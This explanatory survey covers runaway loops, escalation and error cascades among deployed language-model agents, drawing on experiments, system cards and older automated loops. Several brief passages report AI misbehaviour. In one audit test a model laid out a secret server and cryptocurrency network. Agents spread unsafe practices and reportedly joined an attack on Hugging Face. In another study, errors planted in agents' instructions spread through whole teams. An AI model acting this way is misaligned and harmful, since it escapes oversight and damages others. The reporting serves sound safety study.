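# Early evidence of runaway interaction among deployed language-model agents, 2024–2026

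## What runaway interaction is, and the automated loops that came before language models

Runaway interaction is an exchange in which automated systems keep triggering each other, so that messages, cost, stakes or errors persist or grow beyond what any operator intended. Engineers encountered it in email long before language models existed, when an automatic holiday notice reached an address that sent its own notice back, and the two programs kept answering each other. The concern has returned because companies and individuals now let software built on large language models, the technology behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, send messages, review code, negotiate prices and hand work to other software of the same kind.

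### Agents, triggers and stopping bounds

An agent is a language model that takes actions over several steps through tools such as email, chat, a browser or a command line. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the basic cycle, in which the model works out a next step, calls a tool, reads the result, updates its stored state and starts again until it completes the task or reaches a limit. A model's context is the text it reads before each reply. It usually includes the earlier conversation, which the surrounding software has to send again each time because the model retains nothing between replies. Providers count and bill the text in tokens, each about three quarters of an English word.

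An agent's trigger rule determines when it acts. Some agents act on every incoming message, while others run on a timer, say every 30 minutes, and handle whatever has arrived. *Mind Viruses* (2026), a set of experiments on ideas that spread from agent to agent, used several variants. In one, the software put new messages into an agent's context at the start of its turn, with a reminder of how to answer. In another, the agent received only a notice that mail had arrived and had to call a tool to read it. A social-media version presented each contact as part of a periodic "heartbeat" of a network the agent had joined. The trigger rule matters for runaway behavior because an agent that answers every message sends more as traffic grows, while one that runs every 30 minutes and writes one message each time sends 48 a day regardless of how many it receives.

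A stopping bound, such as a cap on turns, time, retries or spending, ends a run regardless of the model's output. The agents in *Mind Viruses*, for example, had ten turns each. *λ_A* (2026), a formal analysis of how developers assemble agents, examined 663 configurations from the code-hosting site GitHub and found six ways of ending a run, including a cap on iterations, a cap on conversation rounds and a search for an agreed phrase in the model's output. The phrase search is not strictly a stopping bound, because a model that never produces the phrase never stops. A group chat with neither a cap nor a phrase search has no built-in way to end.

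Runaway interaction requires at least two automated parties, which distinguishes it from a single agent that keeps retrying a tool. Hou and colleagues found an example of such retrying in the open-source project bisheng. Its code calls a model and, as long as the model requests another web search, adds the search to the history and calls the model again, with no limit on the number of rounds. This can become expensive, but one developer controls the whole loop and can stop it with one cap. When two agents send messages to each other, the loop includes both agents and often two organizations. Each incoming message may start a new run, in which case limiting each agent to 20 steps per run doesn't limit how long the exchange continues. Hou and colleagues give the general rule that a limit helps only if it covers the path that repeats.

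Exchanges between agents can go wrong in several ways, which do not always occur together. In looping, the agents continue without making progress. For example, two assistants may keep thanking each other until someone switches one of them off. The messages in a loop may repeat word for word, but in a semantic loop the wording keeps changing, which makes it much harder for software to detect. In escalation, some quantity rises with each exchange, such as a price or the severity of a threat. When errors compound, each agent builds on the mistakes of the one before it, and this can happen without a loop. If each of ten successive agents independently has a 95 percent chance of passing the work on intact, the whole chain succeeds only about 60 percent of the time. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) models the spread of wrong claims much as epidemiologists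 model infections, with separate terms for exposure, adoption, rejection before the claim spreads further, and later correction.

How a loop starts also matters. Researchers and hobbyists often induce loops by instruction, for instance by telling two agents to keep talking. Induced loops are good evidence of what the systems can do, but weak evidence of how often loops arise in ordinary use. Measuring that frequency requires spontaneous cases.

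### The branching ratio

Whether an exchange dies out or grows depends mainly on the branching ratio, R, which is the average number of new agent messages that one agent message sets off. Below 1 the exchange dies out, at 1 it persists, and above 1 it grows. Suppose that n agents share a channel in which everyone sees every message, and that each of the others answers any given message with probability p. A message then has n − 1 possible respondents, so

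R = p(n − 1)

If two agents are instructed always to reply, then p = 1 and n = 2, which gives R = 1. Every message produces exactly one more, so the exchange continues forever at a constant volume. If five agents share the channel and each replies to half of the messages it sees, R is 0.5 × 4 = 2. Traffic then doubles each round, and the tenth round alone adds about 1,000 new messages. Traffic grows in the second case because each message has more recipients, even though each agent replies to a smaller share of the messages it sees.

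These figures are averages, and chance matters while there are few messages. In the five-agent case, the opening message has a one in sixteen chance of getting no reply, and about 9 percent of such exchanges die out at some point. An exchange with R = 1 can also end. Three agents that each reply half the time have a branching ratio of 1, but they eventually reach a round in which nobody replies. The two-agent exchange is endless because its instruction makes each reply certain.

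When the ratio R is below 1, it also gives the expected size of an exchange. One message leads to an average of R replies, those lead to R² more, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − R) messages including the first. Two agents that each answer 90 percent of messages therefore produce ten messages on average, and two that each answer 99 percent produce a hundred. When R is close to 1, a small change in an agent's instructions can have a large effect on the size of the exchange.

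Measured values can be far below the threshold for runaway growth. Eziz (2026), in *Fast Response or Silence*, analyzed the first week of Moltbook, a social network launched in January 2026 on which only AI agents may post. Among threads with at least one comment, the opening post drew 5.57 direct replies on average, each of those replies drew 0.153, and each reply at the next level drew 0.008. Runaway growth depends on the later numbers, because replies must keep drawing further replies. Eziz estimated a ratio of 0.154 from how quickly threads thin out with depth. Using this ratio in the formula 5.57/(1 − 0.154) gives about 6.6 comments per thread, close to the 6.43 in the archive. It is less certain that the agents themselves account for the low ratio, because the platform's ranking of posts, its moderation or scheduled execution could produce a similar pattern.

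A constant p is a simplification. *Predictability of Collective Behavior in Networks of LLM Agents* (2026) simulated agents that could share a post after seeing how many of the accounts they followed had shared it. Their response varied with that number and with the post's content, and predictions that ignored the number failed. *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?* (2026) applies the same threshold to the way agents revise, contradict and delegate claims. It also notes that growth is limited because the number of agents, their context and the task depth are all finite. R is therefore most useful for describing how an exchange begins.

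### Why long exchanges grow expensive

Two agents at R = 1 send messages at a steady rate, yet each message costs more than the one before. The reason is the re-reading. Before an agent writes message number k, it reads the k − 1 messages that precede it. If each has m tokens, the total input over N messages is

m × (0 + 1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = mN(N − 1)/2

In an exchange of 1,000 messages of 200 tokens each, the agents read 99.9 million tokens and write 200,000. Doubling the number of messages quadruples the reading.

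Caching makes this much cheaper. The provider keeps the processed form of text it has already received and charges less when the next request begins with the same text. *An Empirical Cost Attribution of Context-Compression Gateways in Multi-Turn Coding Agents* (2026) lists Sonnet's prices per million tokens as $3 for fresh input, $0.30 for cached input and $15 for output. At those rates, the 1,000-message exchange costs about $303 without a cache and about $34 with everything but the newest messages cached. The same arithmetic is a useful first check on viral stories about agents' bills, such as one of $47,000.

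Real workloads show a similar gap. In *TurnCost*, Kumar (2026) simulated caching under near-ideal conditions for 600 published runs of coding agents. The cache would have supplied 98.6 percent of input tokens, and ignoring it overstated the cost about sevenfold on average. The number of turns accounted for 84 percent of the variation in cost (on a logarithmic scale), and the average size of tool outputs for only 4 percent. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) found that cache use varied dramatically across several applications. Providers also price cache storage by how long it lasts; *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) used the five-minute rate. An agent that wakes every 30 minutes would gain nothing from a five-minute cache, so a slow loop can cost more per message than a fast one.

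Caching lowers the price of each token, but the bill still grows roughly with the square of the number of messages, so it is nearly four times as high at 2,000 messages as at 1,000. If the software sends only a fixed number of the most recent tokens, the input per turn stops rising and the total grows in proportion to the number of turns. *Agentic Context Management* (2026) compares the two approaches for turns of 500 tokens and a limit of 4,000, where sending the full history costs about 6 times as much at 100 turns and 13 times as much at 200. The same limit would cut the 1,000-message example from 100 million tokens to about 4 million. Some systems replace old messages with a short record of each step, as in *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), so the prompt still grows, but slowly.

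These savings lower the hourly cost of a runaway loop, but the loop can also run longer before anyone notices the bill. An agent with a short history may no longer have in its context the earlier messages that would show the exchange repeating itself.

### Three older loops

None of this arithmetic requires a language model, and the earlier cases are easier to study because the rules on each side were simple.

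**Email autoresponders** are triggered by the arrival of a message. *Recommendations for Automatic Responses to Electronic Mail* (Moore, 2004), an internet standards document also known as RFC 3834, describes the simple case, in which sender and recipient both have autoresponders and each response triggers another, so R = 1. In a worse variant, which engineers call "sorcerer's apprentice mode", each message triggers several more, so R is above 1.

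Moore's remedies affect different parts of the ratio. An automatic reply should carry an Auto-Submitted header field to mark it as automatic, and responders should not answer mail with that mark. Between programs that follow this rule, p falls to zero. A personal responder should also not send the same notice to the same sender more than once in several days, with seven as the default. With this limit, two out-of-office programs that both ignore the header will stop after one notice each. Each response should go to a single recipient, which prevents multiplication, and it may carry an empty return address, to which other responders must not reply. A program can apply all of these rules without understanding the mail. The rules depend on cooperation, and because senders can easily forge addresses, Moore claims only that the measures limit the damage.

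**Wikipedia's bots.** Volunteers on Wikipedia run small programs, called bots, that make routine edits. When a bot finds something on a page that its rules count as wrong, it changes it, and another bot may later change it back. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) tracked these reversals, or reverts, in 13 language editions from 2001 to 2010. Over the decade, bots on the English edition reverted other bots 105 times on average, compared with 3 times for humans reverting humans. Reverts were typically about a month apart, partly because bots work through articles systematically and partly because policy restricts how fast they may edit. Most of the disagreement involved bots that maintained links between language editions. In 2013 many editions moved those links to a central database, Wikidata, and Tsvetkova and colleagues believed that the conflict had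 ended with the move.

Geiger and Halfaker (2017), in *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia*, repeated the analysis on seven language editions and rejected most of this reading. Of 561,936 reverts between bots on article pages, 93.9 percent were not reverted in return. Many of the reverts were routine maintenance. For example, a human editor renames an article and a bot updates the pages that redirect to it. Months later another editor restores the old name, and a different bot updates the same pages again. The logs show the second bot undoing the first bot's work, although both were doing the same job (in one much-publicized case with identical code). Geiger and Halfaker put genuine conflict at about 0.5 percent of the reverts, and at no more than 4 percent on their most conservative estimate. Counting loops among today's agents from message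 logs alone risks the same mistake.

Some bots did get into real loops. From April 2010 to October 2012, a program called Mathbot wrote links in a long form. FrescoBot shortened them every month or two, and Mathbot restored them at its next daily update, for a total of 41 back-and-forth reverts. In July 2016, a bug led CyberBot II to delete parts of references, which AnomieBOT then repaired. The two reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages, including 41 reverts in four days on a single article. In both cases, each revert triggered only one more, so the activity did not grow. Each loop ended after other editors complained and the developer corrected the program, which took more than two years in the first case.

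**The $23 million book.** In the 2011 pricing loop on Amazon, prices escalated even though the number of price changes per day stayed constant. In *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, the biologist Michael Eisen recounts that his laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, and found two new copies on sale for more than a million dollars each. He watched the prices and worked out the sellers' rules. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of its rival, bordeebook, presumably to undercut it slightly. Some hours later, bordeebook reset its price to 1.270589 times profnath's. Eisen suspected that bordeebook did not own the book and needed a margin to buy it elsewhere if an order came in.

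Each rule makes sense on its own. Together they multiply the price in every cycle by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

or about 27 percent a day, which doubles it in just under three days. Had the first factor been 0.78, the product would have been below 1 and the prices would have drifted down. The figures fit closely. On the first day profnath's copy cost $1,730,045.91, which implies about $2.2 million for bordeebook's, and ten cycles at this rate lead to $23.7 million, where the price peaked on April 18. The evidence comes from one outside observer, whose blog was also the basis for the report in The Register (2011), but the pattern he inferred predicted the prices for a week.

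Eisen notes that neither program contained a sanity check. The climb again stopped because somebody noticed. On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's soon followed to $134.97. That was still 1.27 times as high, which suggests that bordeebook's rule was still running. If both rules were in force throughout the climb, the price passed $1,000 about six weeks before the peak, and even a simple price cap in either program would have stopped it there.

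## Experiments in which two models are left to talk to each other

The pricing programs on Amazon each applied a fixed rule to a single number, so Eisen could predict where the prices would go. With a language model on each side, nobody can write down such a rule, so researchers have to run the exchange to see what happens. In the usual design, a short script passes messages between two copies of a model for a set number of turns, giving each copy the other's output as if a user had typed it. Neither copy has a task, and no human writes anything after the opening line.

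The script in these experiments requires a reply to every message, so the conversations are induced loops with a branching ratio of 1 until the turn limit. They are useful for studying what happens to the content of a long exchange without new outside input.

### The Infinite Backrooms

In March 2024 Andy Ayrey, a designer from New Zealand, put one such exchange on a public website. According to Know Your Meme's *Truth Terminal*, he called it the Infinite Backrooms and described it as an "eternal" conversation between two instances of Claude 3 Opus, a model made by Anthropic. The setup encouraged the models to draw pictures with keyboard characters and to explore the "nature of cognition", according to Know Your Meme's *Claude Backrooms*. The Daily Dot reported in October 2024 that the bots wrote to each other as if at a computer's command line. Their output included surreal dialogues about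 consciousness and a mock religion built around an old shock image from the internet.

*truth terminal a reconstruction of events*, a post on the forum LessWrong, says that Ayrey took about 500 of the website's most bizarre conversations, added a paper on AI-generated religions that he had drafted with Claude's help, and used them to further train a Llama model from Meta. The resulting chatbot, Truth Terminal, had a Twitter account. In July 2024 the investor Marc Andreessen gave it $50,000 in Bitcoin. Three months later the chatbot began endorsing a cryptocurrency called GOAT, whose market value passed $1 billion, according to the LessWrong user crvr fr.

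Pirate Wires' *Slop World* gives a different origin, in which Ayrey wanted a model of himself that could talk to Claude forever, and a coding mistake gave too much weight to messages that Claude had refused. In either version a person chose the training text, and Ayrey also supervised the Twitter account. The episode is good evidence that people can carry the output of a loop to another model and then to a market. It is weak evidence of what two models do without encouragement, since Ayrey's instructions already pointed toward the themes that made the site famous.

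### Where Claude models end up

Before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic ran a more controlled version, described in the model's system card, a document on pre-release tests (Anthropic, 2025). Two instances of the model held 200 conversations of 30 turns each, with openings such as "You have complete freedom." In 90 to 100 percent of the conversations, the instances soon turned to consciousness or the nature of their own existence. They moved on to effusive thanks and then to spiritual or poetic language. By turn 30, most had reached themes of cosmic unity, often with Sanskrit words, emoji (including 2,725 spiral emoji in one transcript) or blank messages. The word "consciousness" appeared in every transcript, about 96 times on average.

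Anthropic called this end state a "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had emerged without intentional training. In mathematics, an attractor is a state toward which a process tends from many starting points. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (Ko and Geiping, 2026) applies the 90 percent figure to the whole progression, but the system card gives it only for the early turn to the topic of consciousness and uses "most" for the later stage.

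The same state appeared in tests with assigned tasks. An automated auditor talked with Opus 4 to see whether it would misbehave, and the model reached the bliss state within 50 turns in about 13 percent of these interactions. One interaction began with Opus 4 laying out a secret network of servers and cryptocurrency transfers and ended in single Chinese characters and short paradoxes. The state can therefore occur even when the model has a task, although 50 turns with an automated auditor is not a typical one.

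In its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared several generations of its models, again using 200 conversations of 30 turns for each. Thirty-two percent of Opus 4.1's conversations ended in bliss, but none did for models from the 4.5 generation onward. Consciousness was the main topic in 72 percent of conversations for Sonnet 4, but in fewer than 5 percent for Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview.

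The newer models still got stuck, but in different patterns. Conversations dwindled to exchanges of single emoji in 66 percent of cases for Sonnet 4.6 and 57 percent for Opus 4.6. With Mythos Preview, 55 percent ended in a coherent but circular discussion of why the conversation could not end. In one transcript, an instance writes that it will not answer the next symbol. Its partner sends a symbol with a note of thanks, and the first instance replies with a turtle emoji. The script had prompted it for another message, and it had no way to skip its turn.

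Conversations between models from other companies also tend to end in characteristic ways. A 2026 post from the research training program MATS, *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, describes 30-turn conversations started from five open-ended prompts. Two copies of OpenAI's GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and procedures and revise them through numbered versions. When the prompt asked for a conversation about climbing, they discussed how gyms grade their routes, then polished a one-line summary of the grading problem, and finally sent the same two short sentences back and forth. Two copies of xAI's Grok drifted into strings of barely connected words. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 got less stuck, but they also said goodbye, exchanged blank messages, remarked on the silence and said goodbye again.

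### How often repetition sets in

Most of these observations depend on someone reading transcripts and naming a theme. Maiti, Nimmagadda and colleagues (2025), in *Convergence of Outputs When Two Large Language Models Interact*, looked for successive messages that become nearly the same, which is easier to measure. They paired Mistral Nemo Base, a 12-billion-parameter model from Mistral AI and Nvidia, with Meta's 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Both are base models, which have learned to continue text but have had no further training as assistants. The researchers gave the models no instructions and started each run with one of 50 seed sentences, ten each from Wikipedia, news articles, scientific papers, novels and a chatbot. The models then alternated for 25 turns, with each model producing one output of at most 50 tokens per turn.

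The team compared each output with the one before it in four ways:

- the distance between their embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning;
- the Jaccard distance, 1 − |A ∩ B|/|A ∪ B|, where A and B are the sets of tokens in the two outputs;
- the overlap of short phrases, using a score called BLEU that researchers developed for machine translation;
- the change in a score for how well neighboring words fit together.

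A run counted as converged when the distance stayed below a cutoff for three consecutive outputs. The embedding distance gave the clearest signal. Maiti and colleagues chose the cutoffs using runs they had labeled by hand, so the automatic method is not an independent check on the hand count.

By that hand count, 35 of the 50 runs fell into repetition within 25 turns. With so few runs, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 56 to 81 percent. In one example, a seed about train stations at night led to coffee shops and then to a list of errands, each beginning "I like to go to the local". Repetition began early in some runs and only in the last few turns in others, and the paper gives no average.

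A simple calculation helps in reading the 15 runs that did not converge. Suppose that every turn carries the same risk h of falling into a loop and that no run ever gets out. Then

1 − (1 − h)^25 = 0.70

which gives h of about 4.7 percent. At that rate half of all runs would converge by turn 15, and 91 percent by turn 50. The real risk may not be constant, but under this assumption the 15 runs need no special explanation, since many of them would have converged later. Some had already wandered far from their seed, with abrupt jumps to computer code, lists or numbers.

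### Why the exchanges converge

The usual explanation has two parts, and the first is repetition. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token, given its context, and a pattern that has already occurred several times becomes more probable. Suppose one model writes three similar sentences. The second model reads them and probably adds more of the same. The first then receives a message made up almost entirely of the pattern, which makes any other continuation even less likely. Ko and Geiping cite an earlier experiment by Wang and colleagues in which models repeatedly paraphrased a text and settled into alternating between two versions. Wang's group attributed the alternation to this self-reinforcement.

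The second part is assistants' tendency to agree with and flatter people, which researchers generally trace to the use of human ratings in training. When two assistants talk, each tends to accept the other's last idea and add a little to it. Astral Codex Ten's *The Claude Bliss Attractor* (2025) argues that a bias too slight to notice in an ordinary reply can grow out of control once a model builds repeatedly on its own output. Two copies of the same model also share any such bias, so neither corrects the other.

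As with the two booksellers' prices, the outcome depends on both partners, so a theme that one strengthens can still fade if the other weakens it enough. Replacing one partner should therefore change where a conversation goes.

The experiments separate agreement from literal repetition reasonably well. Maiti and colleagues used models from different developers, without assistant training, and most runs still ended in loops, so literal repetition does not require agreement. Each model read only the other's latest output, at most 50 tokens, so repetition does not require a long history either.

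Escalation can also occur without an agreeable partner. In another test for the Mythos Preview card, a user repeatedly sent only the word "hi". For roughly seven turns the model commented on the odd pattern. It then began a running format, such as a serial story or a newsletter, and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, before its replies shrank to an emoji or a "hi". The user's messages contained nothing to build on, so the elaboration came from the model's own earlier replies.

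Training seems to determine which state a conversation reaches. The best evidence is the MATS post's test of OLMo, an open model whose developers publish copies from successive stages of training. Late in the stage where OLMo learned from example answers, all five conversations ended up repeating two messages word for word. After a further stage that used comparisons between better and worse answers, the conversations became more varied. Late in reinforcement learning, where the model practices and receives a score, four of five became exchanges of brief, meditative messages about listening and waiting. Five conversations per stage is a small sample, but the test shows changes within one model family during training, which a comparison of Grok with Claude cannot show. The finished OLMo models had no single characteristic end state.

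An experiment with different pairings partly supports the prediction about partners. Ko and Geiping had seven models debate 20 controversial topics, such as school uniforms and the death penalty, for 20 turns. Each model debated a copy of itself and then other models, usually with one side for and one against. The researchers converted every message into an embedding and measured the distance between final messages. Each model's debates with its own copy ended in a distinct region of the embedding space, including when neither side had a position to defend. When two different models debated each other, their final messages were on average 23.6 percent closer together than those from their separate self-debates.

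Individual pairs varied widely around the average. GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 nano, both from OpenAI, finished 68 percent closer, which fits the idea that shared training helps. But GPT-4o mini and Google's Gemini Flash finished 53 percent closer despite having different developers, while Grok 4.1 and Gemini Flash ended very slightly farther apart.

Models also differed in how much their partners influenced them. On a scale where 0 means that a model ends where it does when debating itself and 1 means that it ends where its partner usually does, Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 0.27 and GPT-4.1 nano 0.67, although nano took part in only one of the 17 pairings. Haiku's partners also began to comment more on the conversation itself. Anthropic had independently found that this was Haiku 4.5's most common subject when it talked to itself, appearing in half of those conversations.

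The debates also count against a stronger version of the theory, in which every long exchange converges on one fixed message. Under that version, a model's debates with itself on different topics should grow more alike, but the spread across topics narrowed for three of eight models and widened for the other five. The models' stated opinions also did not consistently become more extreme. Two models can settle into a recognizable style while still discussing different things, at least over 20 turns and with a topic to argue about.

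Mixing models does not reliably prevent a loop. The MATS post describes a conversation in which Claude Sonnet and Grok invented a color, drew up a covenant to honor it and wrote a prompt meant to spread the idea to other models. Sonnet then pointed out that they were repeating themselves, and Grok agreed, but the loop continued because the script kept prompting them to reply. They ended by exchanging the same line of symbols. *Where does Sonnet 4.5′s desire to "not get too comfortable" come from?* reports that Claude Sonnet 4 and Kimi K2, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, escalated similarly, writing about cosmic humor in increasingly ornate language.

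### Exits, tasks and interruptions

When Anthropic let the two instances of Opus 4 end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns on average. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they had typically not reached the spiritual language, emoji and silence. Those later behaviours, the best-known result in this literature, therefore appeared mostly in the part of the conversation that the script forced them to have. An agent that can decline to answer may end an exchange long before its content degenerates.

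Instructions have a weaker effect. In the MATS post, GPT-5.2 was told not to design frameworks, write code or number its versions. The conversation began naturally, but by turn 22 the two copies were building a branching decision procedure. When climbing was set as the topic under the same prohibitions, three runs stayed on it, in increasingly technical detail. Asking one copy of Grok to play a human user did not restore ordinary conversation either. A request for help with a spreadsheet turned into a frantic mixture of fantasy football, video games and beer. Tasks that the models invent for themselves don't last long. In Anthropic's tests of successive Claude models, some conversations opened with a small joint project, which faded within a few turns.

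Rates from two-model experiments, such as 70 percent for the base models or 55 percent for Mythos Preview, are not estimates of how often working agents loop. A deployed agent usually has an objective set from outside and a steady supply of text that neither model wrote, such as search results, error messages and new requests from people. Each of these can break a repeating pattern, and the experiments remove them. The experiments also remove the decision whether to reply.

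The MATS post comes somewhat closer to deployment by simulating forum threads with prompts from Moltbook. Claude agents in these threads began discussing consciousness after about 20 turns. Few threads on the real site are likely to get that far, since Eziz found that they thin out quickly. Conversations are more likely to get that far when two agents have a private channel and nobody is watching, as in the night-time exchanges between agents running a shop in Anthropic's Project Vend.

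## Experiments on compounding errors and escalation among agents

Errors can compound among agents even when their messages stay on topic and the run ends on time. Suppose an agent reads a project's files and writes that the code needs version 2 of a software library, when it needs version 1. Language models phrase false statements as fluently as true ones, so the next agent takes the claim as fact and writes code for version 2. A third agent tests that code with version 2 installed, and the tests pass. The original claim no longer appears in any message, but the code and tests still assume it, so correcting it means redoing the work of two agents.

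In *From Spark to Fire*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026) count an error as having spread to an agent if the agent's output states the false claim or its conclusion would fail without it. Searching for the claim's wording would therefore miss agents that rely on the claim without stating it. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) examines a design in which each agent receives the original request and everything earlier agents wrote. This lets the agent compare the earlier work with the request, but also exposes it to every earlier mistake.

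### A ten-step chain with and without a checker

Take again the chain of ten agents that are each 95 percent reliable, and add a checker after every step that catches and repairs half of the errors. The chance of a faulty step falls from 5 to 2.5 percent:

Without a checker: 0.95^10 ≈ 0.60

With a checker: 0.975^10 ≈ 0.78

Checking each step lowers the failure rate over ten steps from 40 to 22 percent, and 20 checked steps are about as reliable as 10 unchecked ones. A single check at the end that repaired half of the faulty results would do about as well, with a failure rate of 20 percent, but each repair might mean redoing all ten steps. If the step-by-step checker also introduces an error into one in 38 correct steps, it cancels its own benefit.

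These figures assume that each step succeeds or fails independently of the others, and that the checker is equally likely to catch any error. Neither assumption is safe when the agents are copies of one model. If every agent fails on the same hard tasks, the failures cluster in fewer runs and the chain succeeds more than 60 percent of the time. At the extreme, if all ten agents fail on the same 5 percent of tasks, the chain succeeds 95 percent of the time. But a checker with the same blind spots as the agents approves the errors it should catch, so it doesn't improve the success rate. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that later agents notice a mistake without being asked to look for one.

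### Teams compared with single agents

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compares how a single agent and four kinds of team perform in practice. In an independent team, several agents work alone and a final step joins their outputs without comparing them. In a centralized team, a lead agent assigns the work and checks what comes back. In a decentralized team, the agents debate one another over several rounds. A hybrid team has a lead agent but also allows some messages between the other agents.

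The paper first appeared in December 2025, and its extended version covers 260 configurations. It tested nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on four sets of tasks, and eight of them on two more, using all five arrangements for each set. The tools and prompts were the same throughout, and teams had the same total computing budget as single agents. The table gives the percentage change in success rate from the single agent to each team, so +81% for financial analysis means a rise from 35 to 63 percent of tasks.

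| Test tasks | Single agent's success | Best team | Worst team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis (Finance Agent) | 35% | centralized, +81% | independent, +57% |
| Web research (BrowseComp-Plus) | 32% | decentralized, +9% | independent, −35% |
| Office work (Workbench) | 63% | decentralized, +6% | independent, −11% |
| Command-line work (Terminal-Bench) | 34% | independent, +2% | centralized, −19% |
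| Software repair (SWE-bench Verified) | 52% | hybrid, −2% | independent, −15% |
| Crafting in the game Minecraft (PlanCraft) | 57% | hybrid, −39% | independent, −70% |

On average, teams did 0.3 percent worse than single agents. They helped most on work that divides naturally, such as the financial tasks, where one agent could read regulatory news while another searched company filings and a third looked at operations. Crafting an object in Minecraft is harder to divide because it is a short sequence in which each step depends on the last. One centralized team assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to three different agents, although only the crafting was necessary. Teams also tended to do worse once a single agent succeeded on more than about 45 percent of tasks, and this result held up best under the paper's stricter statistical tests. The software-repair and command-line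 results are less certain because each configuration attempted only 20 tasks.

Kim and colleagues report error amplification of 17.2 for independent teams, 7.8 for decentralized teams, 5.1 for hybrid teams and 4.4 for centralized teams. These figures are estimates, based on the tokens in records of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. They are not ratios of failed tasks, since single agents already failed on 53 percent of tasks and no team could fail even twice as often. The paper puts the ratio of team failures to single-agent failures at only about 1.1 to 1.3. The average success rates imply ratios of 1.18 for independent teams and 1.01 for centralized ones.

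The 17.2 figure also cannot measure errors passing from agent to agent, because the agents in an independent team exchange no messages. Their mistakes go straight into the combined answer. In the paper's statistical model, this measure of amplification did not significantly predict performance once other factors were included. The evidence that checking helps is stronger. Teams whose agents reviewed one another's work made 22.7 percent fewer factual errors than single agents, while independent teams made 4.6 percent more. On average, however, the reviewing teams completed about as many tasks as a single agent and took roughly four to six times as many turns.

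### Following a planted error

Xie and colleagues studied how errors spread between agents by putting a plausible but outdated notice about a change of data source into the instructions of the first agent in a team. They then counted how many agents relied on it. They repeated this in six widely used frameworks for building agent teams. In five, every agent had adopted the error by the end, including in teams with a reviewer or quality-assurance role.

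The result depends partly on where the error was, because models learn to give their instructions special weight. A plain false claim in an ordinary message did much less damage, reaching the final product in fewer than 12 percent of runs in most of the settings tested. The experiment is therefore good evidence that an error that agents trust can spread through a whole team, but it does not measure how often an agent's own mistakes do so.

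How far an error spread also depended on where in the team it started. In two frameworks with a lead agent at the center, an error that started with the lead reached every agent, while one that started with a worker reached 9.7 percent of the team in one framework and 15.9 percent in the other. A lead agent can thus stop most of its workers' errors from spreading but pass its own on to the whole team. An average success rate doesn't show this weakness of central coordination.

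The paper's model of the spread resembles the branching ratio, with adopted errors in place of messages. Let β be the chance that one agent's use of the error leads a reader to adopt it in the next round, and δ the chance that an agent drops it. If all n agents read one another, the error grows at first when

β(n − 1) > δ

For teams of this kind, the fitted values were β = 0.37 and δ = 0.025. Even with two agents, the left side is about 15 times the right. δ was at most 0.025 in all four team layouts the researchers fitted, so agents that had accepted the error almost never gave it up without outside help.

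Later corrections also have more work to undo. When the researchers intervened at the second message, the team had produced one round of work based on the error; by the sixth message, it had produced 3.9 rounds. Part of this increase follows by definition, because a later intervention leaves more time for the error to spread, so the increase does not show that the agents became more resistant to correction.

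As a remedy, Xie and colleagues built a program that sits between the agents and splits every message into single claims. It compares each claim with a record of claims it has already confirmed. Claims that match go through, and claims that contradict the record go back to the sender for rewriting. The operator can choose whether the program checks all new claims, checks only those from influential agents, or passes them on with a warning. The program prevented the error from reaching the final result in at least 89 percent of runs. Sending messages back could create a loop if an agent keeps repeating a rejected claim, so the program limits the number of retries.

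Checking every claim takes a lot of work, so it helps to know where errors are likely to grow. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured how individual agents respond to faulty input and used these responses to predict the effect on the whole team. Across six team designs and ten sets of knowledge and reasoning tasks, the predicted ranking had a correlation of 0.84 with the observed one, compared with 0.47 for a more direct statistical prediction. They also used the method to choose where to intervene. All the agents ran on models from one family, Qwen, so the accuracy may differ in teams that mix model families.

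Agents can pass on behavior as well as factual claims. Unsafe practices spread between agents in the Agents of Chaos study's live laboratory. In July 2026, agents joined other agents in an attack on Hugging Face.

### Too many subagents

A lead agent also decides how many other agents to start, and a poor decision multiplies the cost. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes a product in which a lead agent plans a search, starts subagents for parts of it, reads their findings and can then start more. Agents in early versions launched 50 subagents for simple queries, searched endlessly for nonexistent sources and distracted one another with too many updates.

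Some of the waste came from vague delegation. When the lead agent asked only for research on "the semiconductor shortage", one subagent researched the 2021 car chip crisis while two others both investigated 2025 supply chains. The developers changed the lead agent's prompt so that it gave each subagent a goal, an output format, advice on tools and sources, and clear limits on its task. They also added rules for how many agents and tool calls to use. A simple factual question should take one agent and 3 to 10 tool calls, a comparison might need two to four subagents with 10 to 15 calls each, and only complex research should use more than ten subagents.

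These rules make overspending less likely, but they are not stopping bounds, because a model can misjudge a query or ignore its prompt. Anthropic's system also retries failed operations and saves its progress at regular checkpoints, so a fault late in a long run does not force it to start again. These ordinary software safeguards protect against crashes and broken tools, but they do less against an unnoticed false claim, because the checkpoint saves the claim along with everything else.

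In Anthropic's data, agents typically used about 4 times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and multi-agent systems about 15 times as many. On an internal research test, a team led by Claude Opus 4 outperformed the same model working alone by 90.2 percent. Anthropic says that teams work mainly because they use enough tokens on the problem. Teams had no extra token budget in the web-research tasks of Kim and colleagues, which helps to explain why the best kind of team gained only 9 percent there, although the two tests also differ in other ways.

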